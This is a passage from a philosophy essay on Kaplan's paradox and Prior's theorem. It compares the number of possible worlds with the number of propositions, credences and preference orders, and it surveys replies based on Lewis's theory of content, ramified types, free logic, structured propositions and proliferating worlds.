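| Utility functions on worlds, with or without rescaling | 2^*κ* | no |
| Preference orders over worlds | 2^*κ* | no |
| Finitely additive credence functions on all sets of worlds | 2^(2^*κ*) | no |
| Credence functions that put weights on countably many worlds | *κ*^ℵ₀ | only if *κ*^ℵ₀ = *κ* |
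| Borel credence functions on a Polish space with *κ* = 2^ℵ₀ | *κ* | yes |
| Continuous utility functions on the same space | *κ* | yes |

The last two families also fit in a set of worlds together. There are 2^ℵ₀ × 2^ℵ₀ = 2^ℵ₀ pairs of a Borel credence function and a continuous utility function, and combining every pair with each of 2^ℵ₀ possible states of the rest of the world requires only 2^ℵ₀ worlds.

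### Beliefs about beliefs

The farmer in the earlier example needed more and more worlds because he did not have to know what he believed. If he always knows his strongest belief about the weather, the first six worlds are enough. In each of them, his strongest overall belief combines his strongest belief about the weather with the belief that he holds it. He has only three possible states of mind, and each occurs in two worlds.

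Adding a second person makes the numbers grow again. Ann and Bob each have the same three possible beliefs about the weather. If Ann also has a view about what Bob believes about the weather, she has 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities to consider. Any non-empty set of these could be her strongest belief, so she has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible beliefs. Bob likewise has 63 possible beliefs about the weather and Ann, so when Ann also considers what Bob believes about her, there are 2 × 63 = 126 possibilities.

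| What Ann's belief is about | Possibilities | Possible beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | 2 | 3 |
| The weather and Bob's belief about the weather | 6 | 63 |
| The weather and Bob's belief about the weather and Ann's belief about it | 126 | 2^126 − 1 |

Each belief in the table determines the ones above it. For example, suppose Ann leaves open exactly two of the six possibilities: either it is raining and Bob believes it is, or it is dry and Bob is undecided. Then she is undecided about the weather. So we need only Bob's most complex belief to describe him at the next stage. That stage has 2 × (2^126 − 1) possibilities, about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the number of beliefs about them has more than 10³⁷ digits.

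Every stage is finite, but the stages form an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, and there are 2^ℵ₀ possible hierarchies. If any non-empty set of Bob's hierarchies could be Ann's strongest belief about him, she would have 2^(2^ℵ₀) possible beliefs at the first infinite stage, and the number would keep growing at later stages. The growth stops if her strongest belief must be a closed set, which here means that she rules out a hierarchy only if she already rules out some finite part of it. Her beliefs at the finite stages then determine her belief about Bob's whole hierarchy, so the infinite stage adds no new possibilities.

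Brandenburger and Keisler survey game theorists' work on whether this process ever ends. Most proofs that it ends, including those for probabilities, rely on restrictions like this one. Several other papers prove that it never ends for less restricted kinds of belief or knowledge.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

In the two best-known theories of rational preference, an agent must rank much more than worlds. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, an act is a function from states to outcomes. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps Ann dry in both the rainy state and the sunny one. But Savage requires her to rank every such function, including one that leaves her soaked if the sun shines and dry if it rains.

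With *κ* states and two outcomes, there are 2^*κ* acts, and one ranking can cover them all. The difficulty arises when the states include Ann's own preferences, because then *κ* states contain at most *κ* rankings. For example, three states and two outcomes, winning a prize or not, give eight acts, and according to OEIS eight things have 545,835 weak orders. Maximizing expected utility leaves only 87 of these, but three states can contain at most three. If Ann wants the prize, her credences in the three states can lead to 43 different rankings. If she wants to avoid it, they can lead to the same 43 in reverse, and if she doesn't care, she is indifferent between all the acts.

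Savage's axioms do not reduce the number of possible preference rankings when there are infinitely many states. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, notes that the axioms guarantee only finitely additive probabilities, so the largest number in the table of sizes applies. The axioms exclude an agent who has credence 0 or 1 in everything, since they require that she can divide the states into events as improbable as she likes. But suppose each state combines a ticket number in a fair infinite lottery with some further fact. Ann can be completely uncertain about the ticket and still give each proposition about the further fact credence 1 if it belongs to a chosen ultrafilter and 0 if it does not. Each of the 2^(2^*κ*) ultrafilters gives her different preferences among bets, so 2^(2^*κ*) rankings satisfy the axioms.

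Including preferences in the states also conflicts with Savage's requirement that any outcome can go with any state. If Ann hates tea in some state, no act can give her the outcome of enjoying a cup of tea in that state.

Savage can avoid these problems by using states that describe only the weather, as in Levin's account of standard decision theory. This is harder in the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, where agents rank propositions. *Separability*, a chapter on utility, explains that someone who prefers one flat to another prefers the proposition that she lives in the first to the proposition that she lives in the second. Acts are propositions too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, Jeffrey evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome conditional on the agent's choosing it.

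The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by the agent's credences. Suppose Ann gives credence 0.2 to a world with utility 10 and credence 0.6 to a world with utility 2. The proposition that one of these two worlds is actual then has desirability

(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 4.

The same formula applies to the proposition that Ann prefers tea to coffee. If every set of worlds is a proposition, an agent who ranks every proposition she is not certain is false must rank many about her own preferences, whether or not they matter to her decision.

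There are again 2^(2^*κ*) possible rankings. Suppose Ann gives credence 1/2 to one world with utility 0 and distributes the other half according to an ultrafilter on worlds that all have utility 1. A proposition that is true at the utility-0 world then has desirability 1/2 if it belongs to the ultrafilter and 0 if it does not. Different ultrafilters therefore give different preferences.

So in both theories, if each world determines the agent's preferences and every set of worlds counts as an event or proposition, some permissible rankings occur at no world. If only Borel sets count, credences are countably additive, and utilities are continuous, there are only as many rankings as worlds.

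### Families of the right size that still fail

Whether an agent can have every state in a family depends on more than the family's size. Even a single state can be impossible, since no world can contain an agent whose strongest belief is that her strongest belief is false, however many worlds there are. Similarly, Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem implies that players cannot have some states even when they can express only countably many propositions about each other.

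Borel credence functions do better at first. As nLab explains, all Polish spaces with 2^ℵ₀ points have the same Borel structure. We can therefore pair the worlds one to one with the Borel credence functions so that propositions about Ann's credences are themselves Borel sets. Ann then has each Borel credence function at exactly one world. She also has credences about her own credences, such as a credence that her credence in rain is above 0.9.

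But this arrangement makes Ann badly mistaken, or at least unsure, about herself in almost every world. Now suppose we require, as game theorists usually do, that she is always certain what her credences are, though she can be uncertain about other things, such as the weather or Bob. Meier describes this as the idea that players should be "selfconscious". If her credences in world *x* differ from her credences in world *y*, then there is no world where she gives credence 1/2 to *x* and 1/2 to *y*. In such a world, she would be certain that she has those credences, so she would have to have them in both *x* and *y*, which is impossible because her credences in the two worlds differ. Adding more worlds does not make this simple credence function possible.

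Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, finds another obstacle, unrelated to size. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to what she considers impossible. A fair coin could land heads on all of infinitely many flips, but the probability of this is less than 1/2^*n* for every *n*. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms therefore proposed infinitesimal credences, greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number. The hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitesimals, can have as few members as the real numbers, so using hyperreal credences need not increase any of the infinite numbers in the table of sizes.

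Easwaran objects that physical agents could not have infinitesimal credences. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on the physical world, that real numbers can describe the physical world completely, and that the dependence is simple enough for standard set theory without the axiom of choice to prove it exists. But that theory cannot prove that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists. So the credences of physical agents in ordinary propositions are not infinitesimal.

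He admits that the first two assumptions are controversial, but thinks anyone who rejects them should have reasons from physics or the philosophy of mind, not just a wish to save a principle about rational credence. If he is right, the same reasoning applies to ultrafilters that rule out each individual world, since proving they exist also requires the axiom of choice. Almost all of the 2^(2^*κ*) credence functions from Pospíšil's proof would then be states of mind that no physical agent could have, even if there were enough worlds for them.

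## The view that most sets of worlds cannot be thought

The simplest way to avoid Kaplan's paradox is to reject his principle, as Lewis (1986) did in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He wrote that "all but an infinitesimal minority" of sets of worlds are not eligible to be the content of a thought, and that nobody could possibly think them (quoted in Lenta 2024, *The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox*).

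Lenta takes this to be a point about our limited cognitive faculties. If it were only that, the reply would not apply to idealized agents, who do not have those limits. But Lewis's theory of what gives a thought its content excludes most sets of worlds even for a thinker with a perfect memory.

### How a thought gets its content

On Lewis's account, a creature has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it, and its brain states do not explicitly name sets of worlds. Its beliefs should fit its evidence, and its behaviour should serve its desires if its beliefs are true.

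In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that these two requirements allow far too many interpretations of an agent. Suppose Ann sees dark clouds and takes her umbrella. In one world where she does this, it rains and she stays dry. In another, a flood destroys her town an hour later. On a sensible interpretation, if she takes the umbrella, she has credence 0.9 in the first world, which has utility 10 for her, and credence 0.1 in the second, which has utility 0, so taking it has an expected utility of 9. A second interpretation swaps both pairs of numbers, so that she is 90% confident of the flood and would be delighted by it. The expected utility is still 9. She sees the same clouds and does the same thing in both worlds, so her evidence and behaviour fit the two interpretations equally well.

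To exclude the perverse interpretation, Lewis added that the right interpretation must give the creature reasonable beliefs and desires. Whether they are reasonable depends partly on how natural their contents are. Being green is a fairly natural property, because green things resemble one another. Being green until 2050 and blue afterwards is less natural. As a rough measure, Lewis counted a property as less natural the longer its definition in terms of the most basic properties.

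Some sets of worlds have no pattern, as if a coin flip had decided whether to include each world. Ann could think such a proposition only if assigning it to her made better sense of her than any alternative. But countless worlds differ in ways that don't affect what she sees or does. So for nearly every patternless set, there should be a simpler one that fits her evidence and behaviour just as well, and she then thinks the simpler one.

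Lewis had reasons for this restriction unrelated to counting worlds, so his reply to Kaplan is not ad hoc. As Stalnaker (2004) explains in *Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis used it to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that if predicates can stand for any collections of things, almost any consistent theory has an interpretation that makes it true, so it is hard to see how a theory could be wrong. Lewis answered that predicates must stand for fairly natural properties. Putnam had anticipated this answer and objected that the word "natural" needs an interpretation too. Lewis replied that an interpretation must *conform* to the restriction, which takes more than making a sentence about the restriction true.

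Stalnaker finds this reply persuasive, but he doubts that the account carries over from language to thought. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz warns against treating the account of language as Lewis's theory of belief, since Lewis did not think that people have beliefs by storing sentences in a mental language. The difference affects how much an ideal agent can think. If the restriction applies only to the meanings of words, a long enough sentence made of natural words can still describe a very unnatural set of worlds. If it applies to whole beliefs, the agent cannot have a belief with that set as its content, however long a sentence the agent can use to describe it.

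The philosopher Edward Elliott makes a more basic objection in his draft *Of Mice and Madmen*. Lewis defined mental states by their typical causes and effects in a population. Elliott argues that we can swap the states of particular individuals without changing what is typical, so anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. If he is right, Lewis's definitions do not exclude scrambled contents. But this would not rescue Kaplan's principle, which requires a world where Ann is thinking one particular proposition and nothing else. A world where every interpretation of her is equally good does not meet that requirement.

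### Storage limits

Limited memory also prevents a thinker from believing most propositions, but for a different reason. A neural network with 10¹² weights of sixteen bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it has at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings. Forty-four independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 44 lamps is on, can combine in 2^44 ways, or about 1.76 × 10¹³. There are therefore 2^(2^44) propositions about these facts, which is more than the number of settings.

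If each setting gives the network one strongest belief about the lamps, fewer than one in 10^(4.7 × 10¹¹) propositions can be that belief. Counting the network's current input along with its weights makes little difference, because a million words at 20 bits each add only 2 × 10⁷ bits. With 43 lamps, there would be enough settings for every proposition.

To store an arbitrary proposition about the lamps, a machine needs one bit for each combination, to record whether the proposition is true for that combination. For 44 lamps this takes about 2.2 terabytes, which is more than the network's 2 terabytes. Each extra lamp doubles the requirement. With 266 lamps, even a machine with 10⁸⁰ bits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would be too small.

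None of this limits an ideal agent, who can have as much memory as she needs. The propositions are only about the lamps, which are separate from the machine, so a larger machine does not create more propositions, as it would if they were also about the machine's own states.

### A principle that is false in Kaplan's own logic

Lenta reports that most philosophers who keep the possible-worlds account of propositions reject Kaplan's principle, as Lewis did. Bacon and colleagues name Martin Davies and John Divers as others who hold that the principle is false because there are too few worlds. Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014) went further in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, finding that the principle is a logical falsehood in the system of logic in which Kaplan stated it.

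According to Lenta, their proof relies on two principles: that whatever is necessarily so is so, and that every sentence of the logic expresses a proposition. It shows that for any property of propositions, at least one proposition could not be the only one with that property. This result is closely related to Prior's theorem and, like it, covers more than attitudes. Lenta notes that Lewis's reply works only if the property in Kaplan's principle is something like being thought, whereas the logical proof works for every property.

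Kaplan objects that possible-worlds semantics settles a question logic should leave open. The result also weakens this objection, because his own logic settles the question the same way even without a possible-worlds interpretation.

Kaplan's principle is also provably false in the logic that Richard Montague designed for analysing natural language, but Lindström takes this as a sign that such logics are too strong rather than that the principle is false. The proof shows only that the principle and the logic conflict, so it doesn't settle which to reject. Lewis's account gives an independent reason to reject the principle. If most sets of worlds are too scrambled for anyone to think, the principle would have exceptions even in a much weaker logic.

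Rejecting the principle is less helpful if there are impossible worlds, which some philosophers add to distinguish between propositions that are true in all the same possible worlds. Takashi Yagisawa noticed that adding them brings the paradox back. If a proposition could not be Ann's only thought, there is an impossible world where it is her only thought, so every proposition again has a world of its own.

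### Why a simple proposition can be out of reach

Lewis's explanation does not cover Prior's proposition, "Everything Ann is thinking at noon is false", which is short and easy to understand. It must be an eligible content, since Bob can think it, yet it cannot be Ann's only thought at noon. Defining "thinking" in basic physical terms might take a very long time, but Bob's thought would need the same definition.

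A defender of Lewis can say that Prior's proposition is an exception for a separate reason. It is logically impossible for it to be Ann's only thought at noon, and logical impossibilities do not need a psychological explanation. Bacon and colleagues give an example where this is plainly right. On each of sixteen days, you stand on a different square of a large chessboard and touch any squares you like. You never spend a day touching all and only the squares that you don't touch while standing on them. No force is needed to prevent this, because you can't touch a square on a day when you are not touching it.

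Ann's case differs from that of the squares because there is a particular set of worlds that is not her only thought in any possible world. This is the set of worlds where everything she is thinking at noon is false. It is the same set whichever world is actual, since the possible worlds already include everything she might have thought at noon. The set of squares you don't touch while standing on them can vary. Suppose it turns out to be the four corners. You could have touched exactly the four corners on Tuesday, and the description would then have fitted different squares, so there is no particular set of squares that you were unable to touch.

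Bacon and colleagues also describe a harder version of the chessboard puzzle. You now have a book of descriptions, and you touch a square indirectly by putting your finger on a description that fits it. On Tuesday, the only description you put your finger on is "a square that you do not touch indirectly on Tuesday". If you do not touch a given square indirectly that day, the description fits it, so you do touch it indirectly. If you do touch it indirectly, the description must fit it, so you do not. Nothing can stop you from putting your finger on the description, so either it cannot have the meaning it appears to have, or there is no such property for it to express.

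They make the same point about speech. Suppose a man who has never spoken is about to die, and he starts to say that everything he has ever seemed to say is false. It would be absurd to expect logic to "clamp his larynx". He can make the sounds, just as Ann can run through the words in her head. The question is why Ann's state at noon lacks the content that a similar state would have in Bob, or in Ann an hour later.

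Williamson accepts that we can learn such things from logic. He thinks logic is distinguished by its generality and can be as informative as any other science. But he worries that cases like the sentence on Kaplan's whiteboard make Prior's theorem look false about events that anyone can observe. He offers no explanation himself, but suggests looking for one in an externalist theory of content, on which what a person thinks depends on many conditions that are not obvious to her or anyone else.

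Lewis's account can partly explain this. Ann thinks whatever the best interpretation of her assigns to her, and no consistent interpretation makes Prior's proposition her only thought at noon. The best interpretation must therefore assign her some other thought, perhaps that everything she was thinking just *before* noon was false. This problem does not arise for Bob, so he can use the same words to express Prior's proposition. Ann is no less capable than Bob, and the difference comes entirely from what the thought is about.

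This explains why Ann lacks the thought, but not which thought she has instead. Skow's account of desire leaves the same question open. Bacon and colleagues raise this problem for anyone who holds that a speaker in such a case has said something other than what he seemed to say.

### What an agent with unlimited memory could think

Much of what people cannot think is out of reach only in practice. In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) points out that nearly all the meaningful sentences of English are too long for anyone ever to use. An agent who could handle sentences of any finite length could use all ℵ₀ of them, including one for every proposition about any finite number of lamps.

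Most propositions about 44 lamps are as patternless as the scrambled sets of worlds, but this need not make them ineligible on Lewis's account. Suppose a reliable source gives Ann a 2.2-terabyte list of combinations and tells her that the actual combination is on it. She then refuses every bet on a combination not on the list and considers bets on all the others. If we took her to believe a more patterned proposition instead, some of these choices would look irrational. She believes the scrambled proposition because it makes the best sense of her evidence and behaviour.

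If there is a lamp for every whole number, there are 2^ℵ₀ combinations and 2^(2^ℵ₀) propositions about them. Finite sentences can no longer express all of these propositions. An infinite memory with one yes-or-no entry for each whole number is also too small, because it has only 2^ℵ₀ states. It can store any closed set of combinations, because Ann can record, for each n, which settings of the first n lamps she rules out. To be able to store any proposition about the lamps, she needs an entry for each of the 2^ℵ₀ combinations.

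We can suppose that she has such a memory, but it has 2^(2^ℵ₀) possible states. If the worlds specify her memory as well as the lamps, there are at least that many worlds and even more propositions. So no memory is large enough to store every proposition about worlds that specify its own state, although for any subject that does not include Ann's own mind, some memory is large enough.

Some propositions may also be out of reach for reasons other than limited memory. Suppose many worlds differ only in the arrangement of galaxies so distant that Ann will never have evidence about them or affect them. She can still think that none of these galaxies contains life, because that proposition is fairly natural. But neither her evidence nor her behaviour could favour a scrambled set of these worlds over a tidier one, as the list did with the lamps. If Lewis is right that beliefs are not sentences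 in the head, she could not think the proposition corresponding to the scrambled set, however much memory she had. If beliefs are sentences, she could think it by storing a long enough description of the worlds in the set, infinitely long if necessary.

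## The view that the theory of propositions or worlds must change

Kaplan thought that logic should allow any proposition to be someone's only thought, so he concluded that possible-worlds semantics must change. Others have proposed changes to the logic of "every proposition", to propositions themselves and to worlds. Each proposal faces both the counting argument, which relies on Cantor's theorem and a fixed collection of worlds, and Prior's proof, which relies on neither. Several proposals answer only one of these arguments.

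### Orders of propositions

Kaplan favoured the ramified theory of types, which Russell devised to avoid paradoxes of this kind. As Lindström describes Kaplan's version, every proposition has an order: 0, 1, 2 and so on. The words "every proposition" cover only the propositions of a particular order, and a proposition expressed with these words has a higher order than the ones it covers. In Kaplan's picture, propositions of order 0 concern only where earth, air, fire and water are. Propositions of order 1 can also concern propositions of order 0, such as which of them Ann is thinking.

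This blocks step 2 of Prior's proof. Ann can no longer think that everything she is thinking is false, but she can think that every order-0 proposition she is thinking is false. This thought has order 1, so it is not one of the propositions it is about. If it is her only thought, she is thinking no order-0 propositions, so the thought is true, just as "all of Ann's yachts are white" is true if she has no yachts.

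To see what happens to the counting argument, suppose the only order-0 question is whether it is raining, and Ann never has more than one thought. There are two order-0 worlds and four order-0 propositions. An order-1 world also settles which of those four Ann is thinking, if any, so there are 2 × 5 = 10 order-1 worlds. They have 1,024 subsets, including the four order-0 propositions. For example, "It is raining" is now the set of the five order-1 worlds with rain. An order-2 world also settles which of the 1,024 Ann is thinking, if any.

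| Order | Worlds | Propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 2^2050 |

By Cantor's theorem, propositions outnumber worlds at every order. But each proposition of a given order is Ann's only thought at two worlds of the next order, one where it rains and one where it doesn't. So a version of Kaplan's principle is true, and no order has to contain a world for each of its own propositions.

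On the ramified theory, nobody can talk about all propositions at once. Whittle (2009), in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions*, gives the example "knowledge implies truth", which is meant to cover every proposition that anyone could know but on this theory can only be a separate claim for each order. C. Anthony Anderson noticed that the theory's central claim, that every proposition has an order, is itself about all propositions. *On Hierarchical Propositions* argues that the charge that this approach ruins the logic has no force on a plausible conception of the hierarchy. The formal systems are also hard to use. Anderson proved that one of them is consistent, but Lindström calls it extremely complicated.

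A deeper problem is that the example treats Ann's thoughts as independent of the order-0 facts. Suppose instead that the order-0 facts include all the physical facts, and that these determine what she thinks. Then each order-0 world has only one order-1 world, and the number of worlds stops growing from one order to the next. Bacon and colleagues show how this revives Prior's argument. Let Fire be the order-0 proposition, perhaps a very long one about the elements, that is true at exactly the worlds where every order-0 proposition Ann is thinking is false. If Fire were her only thought, it would be true if and only if it was false. So some order-0 proposition cannot be her only thought. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that the physical facts determine her thoughts, or by denying that combinations of order-0 propositions are always propositions. Bacon and colleagues call responses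 of the second kind "a little desperate".

Lindström proposes a milder change, on which the available propositions depend on the context and "all propositions" covers only those. He turns the diagonal argument into a theorem about any such range. If every proposition in the range could be Ann's only thought, then the proposition that every proposition in the range she is thinking is false lies outside the range. She can think that proposition and nothing else, as long as it is not available in her context. This keeps Kaplan's principle without dividing propositions into orders. But nobody in that context can truly say "there is a proposition she is thinking, and it is this one", because "there is a proposition" also covers only the available propositions.

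### Free logic

Both approaches restrict universal instantiation, the rule that whatever holds of every proposition holds of any particular one. An argument by J. H. Harris shows that the ramified theory must restrict it. If "every₀" and "every₁" both obeyed the rule without restriction, then any feature that every₀ proposition had would belong to each particular proposition, and so every₁ proposition would have it. The reverse would hold for the same reason, so the two expressions would be equivalent and the orders would collapse into one.

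Bacon and colleagues therefore ask what happens if we restrict the rule without introducing orders. Such logics are called free logics, and philosophers first used them for empty names, which refer to nothing. Alice can say that Pegasus flies even though there is no object that she says flies. Similarly, Kaplan can write on his whiteboard that everything he writes there at midnight is false, even though there is nothing that he writes. Prior agreed that Kaplan writes nothing, but he inferred that Kaplan does not write that everything he writes is false, and free logicians reject that inference.

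In one of their models, which has three worlds, "every proposition" covers only the proposition true at all three and the proposition true at none.

| World | What Ann is thinking | Is everything she is thinking false? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | no |
| *b* | the empty set | yes |
| *c* | {*b*, *c*} | yes |

At *c*, Ann is thinking {*b*, *c*}, which "every proposition" does not range over. None of the propositions it does range over is one she is thinking at *c*, so "everything she is thinking is false" is vacuously true there. That sentence is true at exactly *b* and *c*, so at *c* she is thinking Prior's proposition and nothing else, and it is true. Each of the two propositions that "every proposition" ranges over is also the only one she is thinking at some world, so Kaplan's principle is true in this model.

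The restriction need not be as severe as covering just two propositions. Suppose there are ℵ₀ worlds, and "every proposition" covers the sets of worlds that are finite or leave out only finitely many worlds. There are ℵ₀ such sets, so we can pair them one to one with the worlds and let each set be Ann's only thought at the world paired with it. Prior's proposition is the diagonal set for this pairing, so it cannot be one of the paired sets. "Every proposition" therefore does not cover it, and Kaplan's principle is again true. In this model Ann never thinks Prior's proposition. Bacon and colleagues also build larger models in layers, much like Kaplan's orders, in which Ann can think whatever a sentence of their formal language expresses, and nothing else.

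Bacon and colleagues are still pessimistic. One reason is that the range of "every proposition" can't include everything we would expect. In the three-world model it includes the necessary truth, but not the proposition that Ann is thinking the necessary truth, which is {*a*}. More generally, they prove that if the range includes the necessary truth and is closed under "not", "and", "Ann is thinking that" and "every", then it also includes Prior's proposition, and the contradiction returns.

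This approach also has difficulty with ordinary remarks. If Kaplan says that everything the Pope says is false, he seems to express a proposition. But Kaplan might have been the Pope, and then the same remark would have been paradoxical, so on this approach it would have expressed no proposition. Either which propositions exist varies from world to world, or Kaplan's remark expresses no proposition even when he is not the Pope.

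Some paradoxes also arise without the restricted rule. Suppose Ann is thinking all the propositions that have the same truth value as "everything Ann is thinking is false", and no others. If that sentence is true, she is thinking every truth, so not everything she is thinking is false. If it is false, she is thinking only falsehoods, so it is true. This assumes only that "every proposition" covers at least one truth. Anyone who insists that Ann could think Prior's proposition alone will probably find this combination of thoughts possible too. Bacon and colleagues consider the reply that Ann can think Prior's proposition just by running a sentence through her head, but cannot control which propositions there are. The cases do differ in this way, but once we have to reject one such intuition, Bacon and colleagues see less reason to keep the other.

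Free logic also weakens general claims, as orders do. "Whatever anyone knows is true" no longer implies that if Ann knows that everything she is thinking is false, then everything she is thinking is false. We can still accept every sentence of the form "if Ann knows that A, then A". But the form itself is not true or false, and its instances cover only what some sentence can express.

Bacon and colleagues are inclined to accept Prior's theorem and give up Kaplan's principle. They add that there may be several relations of thinking, which our word "thinking" does not distinguish. Ann could then think, in one sense, that everything she is thinking in another sense is false. This would explain why Prior's theorem looks wrong, but it would not save Kaplan's principle, because for each sense of "thinking" there would still be more propositions than worlds.

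### Finer propositions

Sets of worlds are too coarse for some purposes, since they make all necessary truths the same proposition. Many philosophers prefer structured propositions, which have parts as sentences do. The proposition that Italy borders France, for example, might consist of Italy, France and the relation of bordering. Kaplan's counting argument applies to structured propositions too, because drawing finer distinctions between propositions never reduces their number. Structured propositions also lead to the contradiction that Russell found and Myhill rediscovered, which sets of worlds avoid.

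According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox*, Russell discovered this paradox in 1902, a year after his better-known paradox about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. For each class of propositions, there is a proposition that every member of the class is true. If propositions have parts, the class is part of the proposition about it, so different classes give different propositions. Some of these propositions belong to the class they are about. For example, the proposition that every member of the class of all propositions is true belongs to that class. But the proposition that every member of the class of propositions about cheese in France is true does not belong to its class, because it is not about cheese in France. Let *w* be the class of all such propositions that do not belong to the class they are about, and let *r* be the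 proposition that every member of *w* is true. Then *r* is in *w* if and only if *r* is not in *w*.

Whittle gives a version of the argument that doesn't use classes. The proposition that Paris is a city ascribes a property, being a city, that the proposition itself lacks. The proposition that Paris is abstract ascribes a property that it has, assuming that propositions are abstract. Let *R* be the property of ascribing a property that one lacks. Then the proposition that Paris has *R* has *R* if and only if it does not. The argument works only if each proposition ascribes one particular property to one particular thing. A set of worlds doesn't do this, because the same set can correspond to many different ascriptions.

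The usual repair is to arrange structured propositions in a hierarchy, which has the same drawbacks as before. In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment instead uses assumptions about grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts that make it hold, to argue that some of the propositions or properties in the paradox do not exist. This gives a reason for rejecting them other than the contradiction itself. But he leaves extending the approach to every version of the paradox for future work.

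Others still treat propositions as sets of worlds but add impossible worlds. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, but if they are distinct at some impossible world, the sentences "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" can be true at different sets of worlds. However, proponents of this view usually want an impossible world for every impossibility, so Kaplan's paradox returns, as Yagisawa noticed. Lewis's reply no longer helps, because even if a set is too scrambled for anyone to think, it is Ann's only thought at some impossible world.

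Impossible worlds need not obey logic, so there could be a single impossible world where Ann's only thought is *p* and her only thought is also *q*, for any propositions *p* and *q* that need a world. To block the argument, any proposition that is her only thought at an impossible world must also not be her only thought there. But then "*p* is Ann's only thought" is true at exactly the same worlds as "*p* is and is not Ann's only thought", at least if it is impossible for *p* to be her only thought. These are plainly different claims, and impossible worlds were supposed to distinguish such claims.

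Another option is to identify a proposition with the set of situations that make it true, where a situation can be much smaller than a world. Anne's situation at her desk makes it true that she is working, but it makes no claim about Venus true or false. Sets of situations can distinguish necessary truths from one another without impossible worlds. If "possible" and "impossible" are then explained using only possible worlds, an impossibility is what holds at no possible world, and Yagisawa's argument does not apply. This solves only the problem that impossible worlds added. Kaplan's principle is still false, because there are at least as many sets of situations as sets of possible worlds.

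### Too many worlds for a set

If the worlds are too numerous to form a set, just as the sets are, Cantor's theorem does not apply to them. Schwarz's *On the cardinality of worlds* gives a reason to think there are that many worlds, and the reason does not depend on claims about thoughts. Suppose there are exactly *κ* worlds. It seems possible for there to be *κ* objects that each either have or lack some property, which would give 2^*κ* possibilities, more than there are worlds. More simply, if there could be *κ* objects for every infinite number *κ*, then no *κ* is large enough to count the worlds.

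Grim (1997), in *Worlds by supervenience*, strengthens Kaplan's argument for the same conclusion. He uses the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite. Any collection of ordinals has a first member, and there are too many ordinals to form a set. Grim asks whether, for each ordinal, he could write at a certain moment a phrase true of that ordinal and no other. If there were ordinals for which he couldn't, there would be a first one. But he could write "the first ordinal for which this is impossible", which would be true of exactly that ordinal. So he could do it for every ordinal, and there are at least as many worlds as ordinals.

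Lewis could not answer Grim's argument by saying that most ordinals are unthinkable, because the argument picks out the first unthinkable one. But the argument resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes", which is itself a phrase of under twenty words. Someone who denies that this phrase describes a number can also deny that Grim's description picks out an ordinal. Schwarz's argument does not have this weakness, but it depends on the assumption that there is no limit to how many objects there could be.

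If there is no set of all worlds, then for every set of worlds there can be a world where Ann is thinking just the corresponding proposition. Chalmers, in *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2011), compares this to the fact that there are no more sets of sets than sets. But he points out that sets of worlds would then be poor candidates for propositions, because every set of worlds leaves out nearly all worlds, including all the sufficiently large ones. "There are particles" should be true at too many worlds to form a set. Negation also fails, because the worlds outside a set never form a set.

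Schwarz mentions that we could still talk about worlds in the plural without collecting them into a set. A proposition would then just be some worlds, however many. This restores negation, but the paradox also returns, because the diagonal argument works in the plural too. Suppose that for any worlds, there is a world where Ann's only thought is that one of them is actual. Now take the worlds where she has just one thought and it is false. By our supposition, there is a world w where her only thought is that one of those worlds is actual. Then w is one of those worlds if and only if it is not.

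Schwarz also considers giving up a single, fixed totality of worlds. There might be an endless series of larger and larger sets of worlds, or "possible" might always be relative to an agent, a language or a purpose. Perhaps no human thought could be correct if there were *κ* objects and incorrect if there were some other huge number. A theory of human thought could then treat the two cases as one possibility, and its worlds would form a set. Far more capable agents might be able to tell the cases apart, but Schwarz asks whether we have to allow for agents who can draw every distinction. A theory of idealized agents that uses such a set of worlds must therefore limit the idealization. The set still has more subsets than members, so Kaplan's principle fails within any such theory that counts every subset as a proposition.

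He also questions whether infinite numbers always measure a definite size. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle where the number of points on a line falls in the sequence of infinite numbers. If there is no fact of the matter, then "there are as many objects as points on a line" may describe a single possibility that we cannot place in that sequence. The argument from *κ* objects would then lose its premise that each infinite number gives a separate possibility.

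### Worlds that nobody can rule out

Some theories use a broader kind of possibility. Water is H₂O in every possible world, but people in the eighteenth century could not rule out that it was something else. An epistemically possible world is a way the world might be for all anyone could know *a priori* (without relying on observation). Chalmers calls these worlds scenarios and uses them to explain how thoughts that are true in the same possible worlds can still differ.

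Whittle argues that there cannot be a scenario for everything that seems epistemically possible. Suppose that every complete and logically consistent description has a scenario. Take a property with no logical structure, such as being green. Logic doesn't settle which things are green, even for scenarios, which nobody would expect to have a colour. So for every class of scenarios, it is logically consistent that its members are green and all other scenarios are not. Each class then has its own scenario, in which its members are the only green scenarios, and the diagonal argument gives a contradiction.

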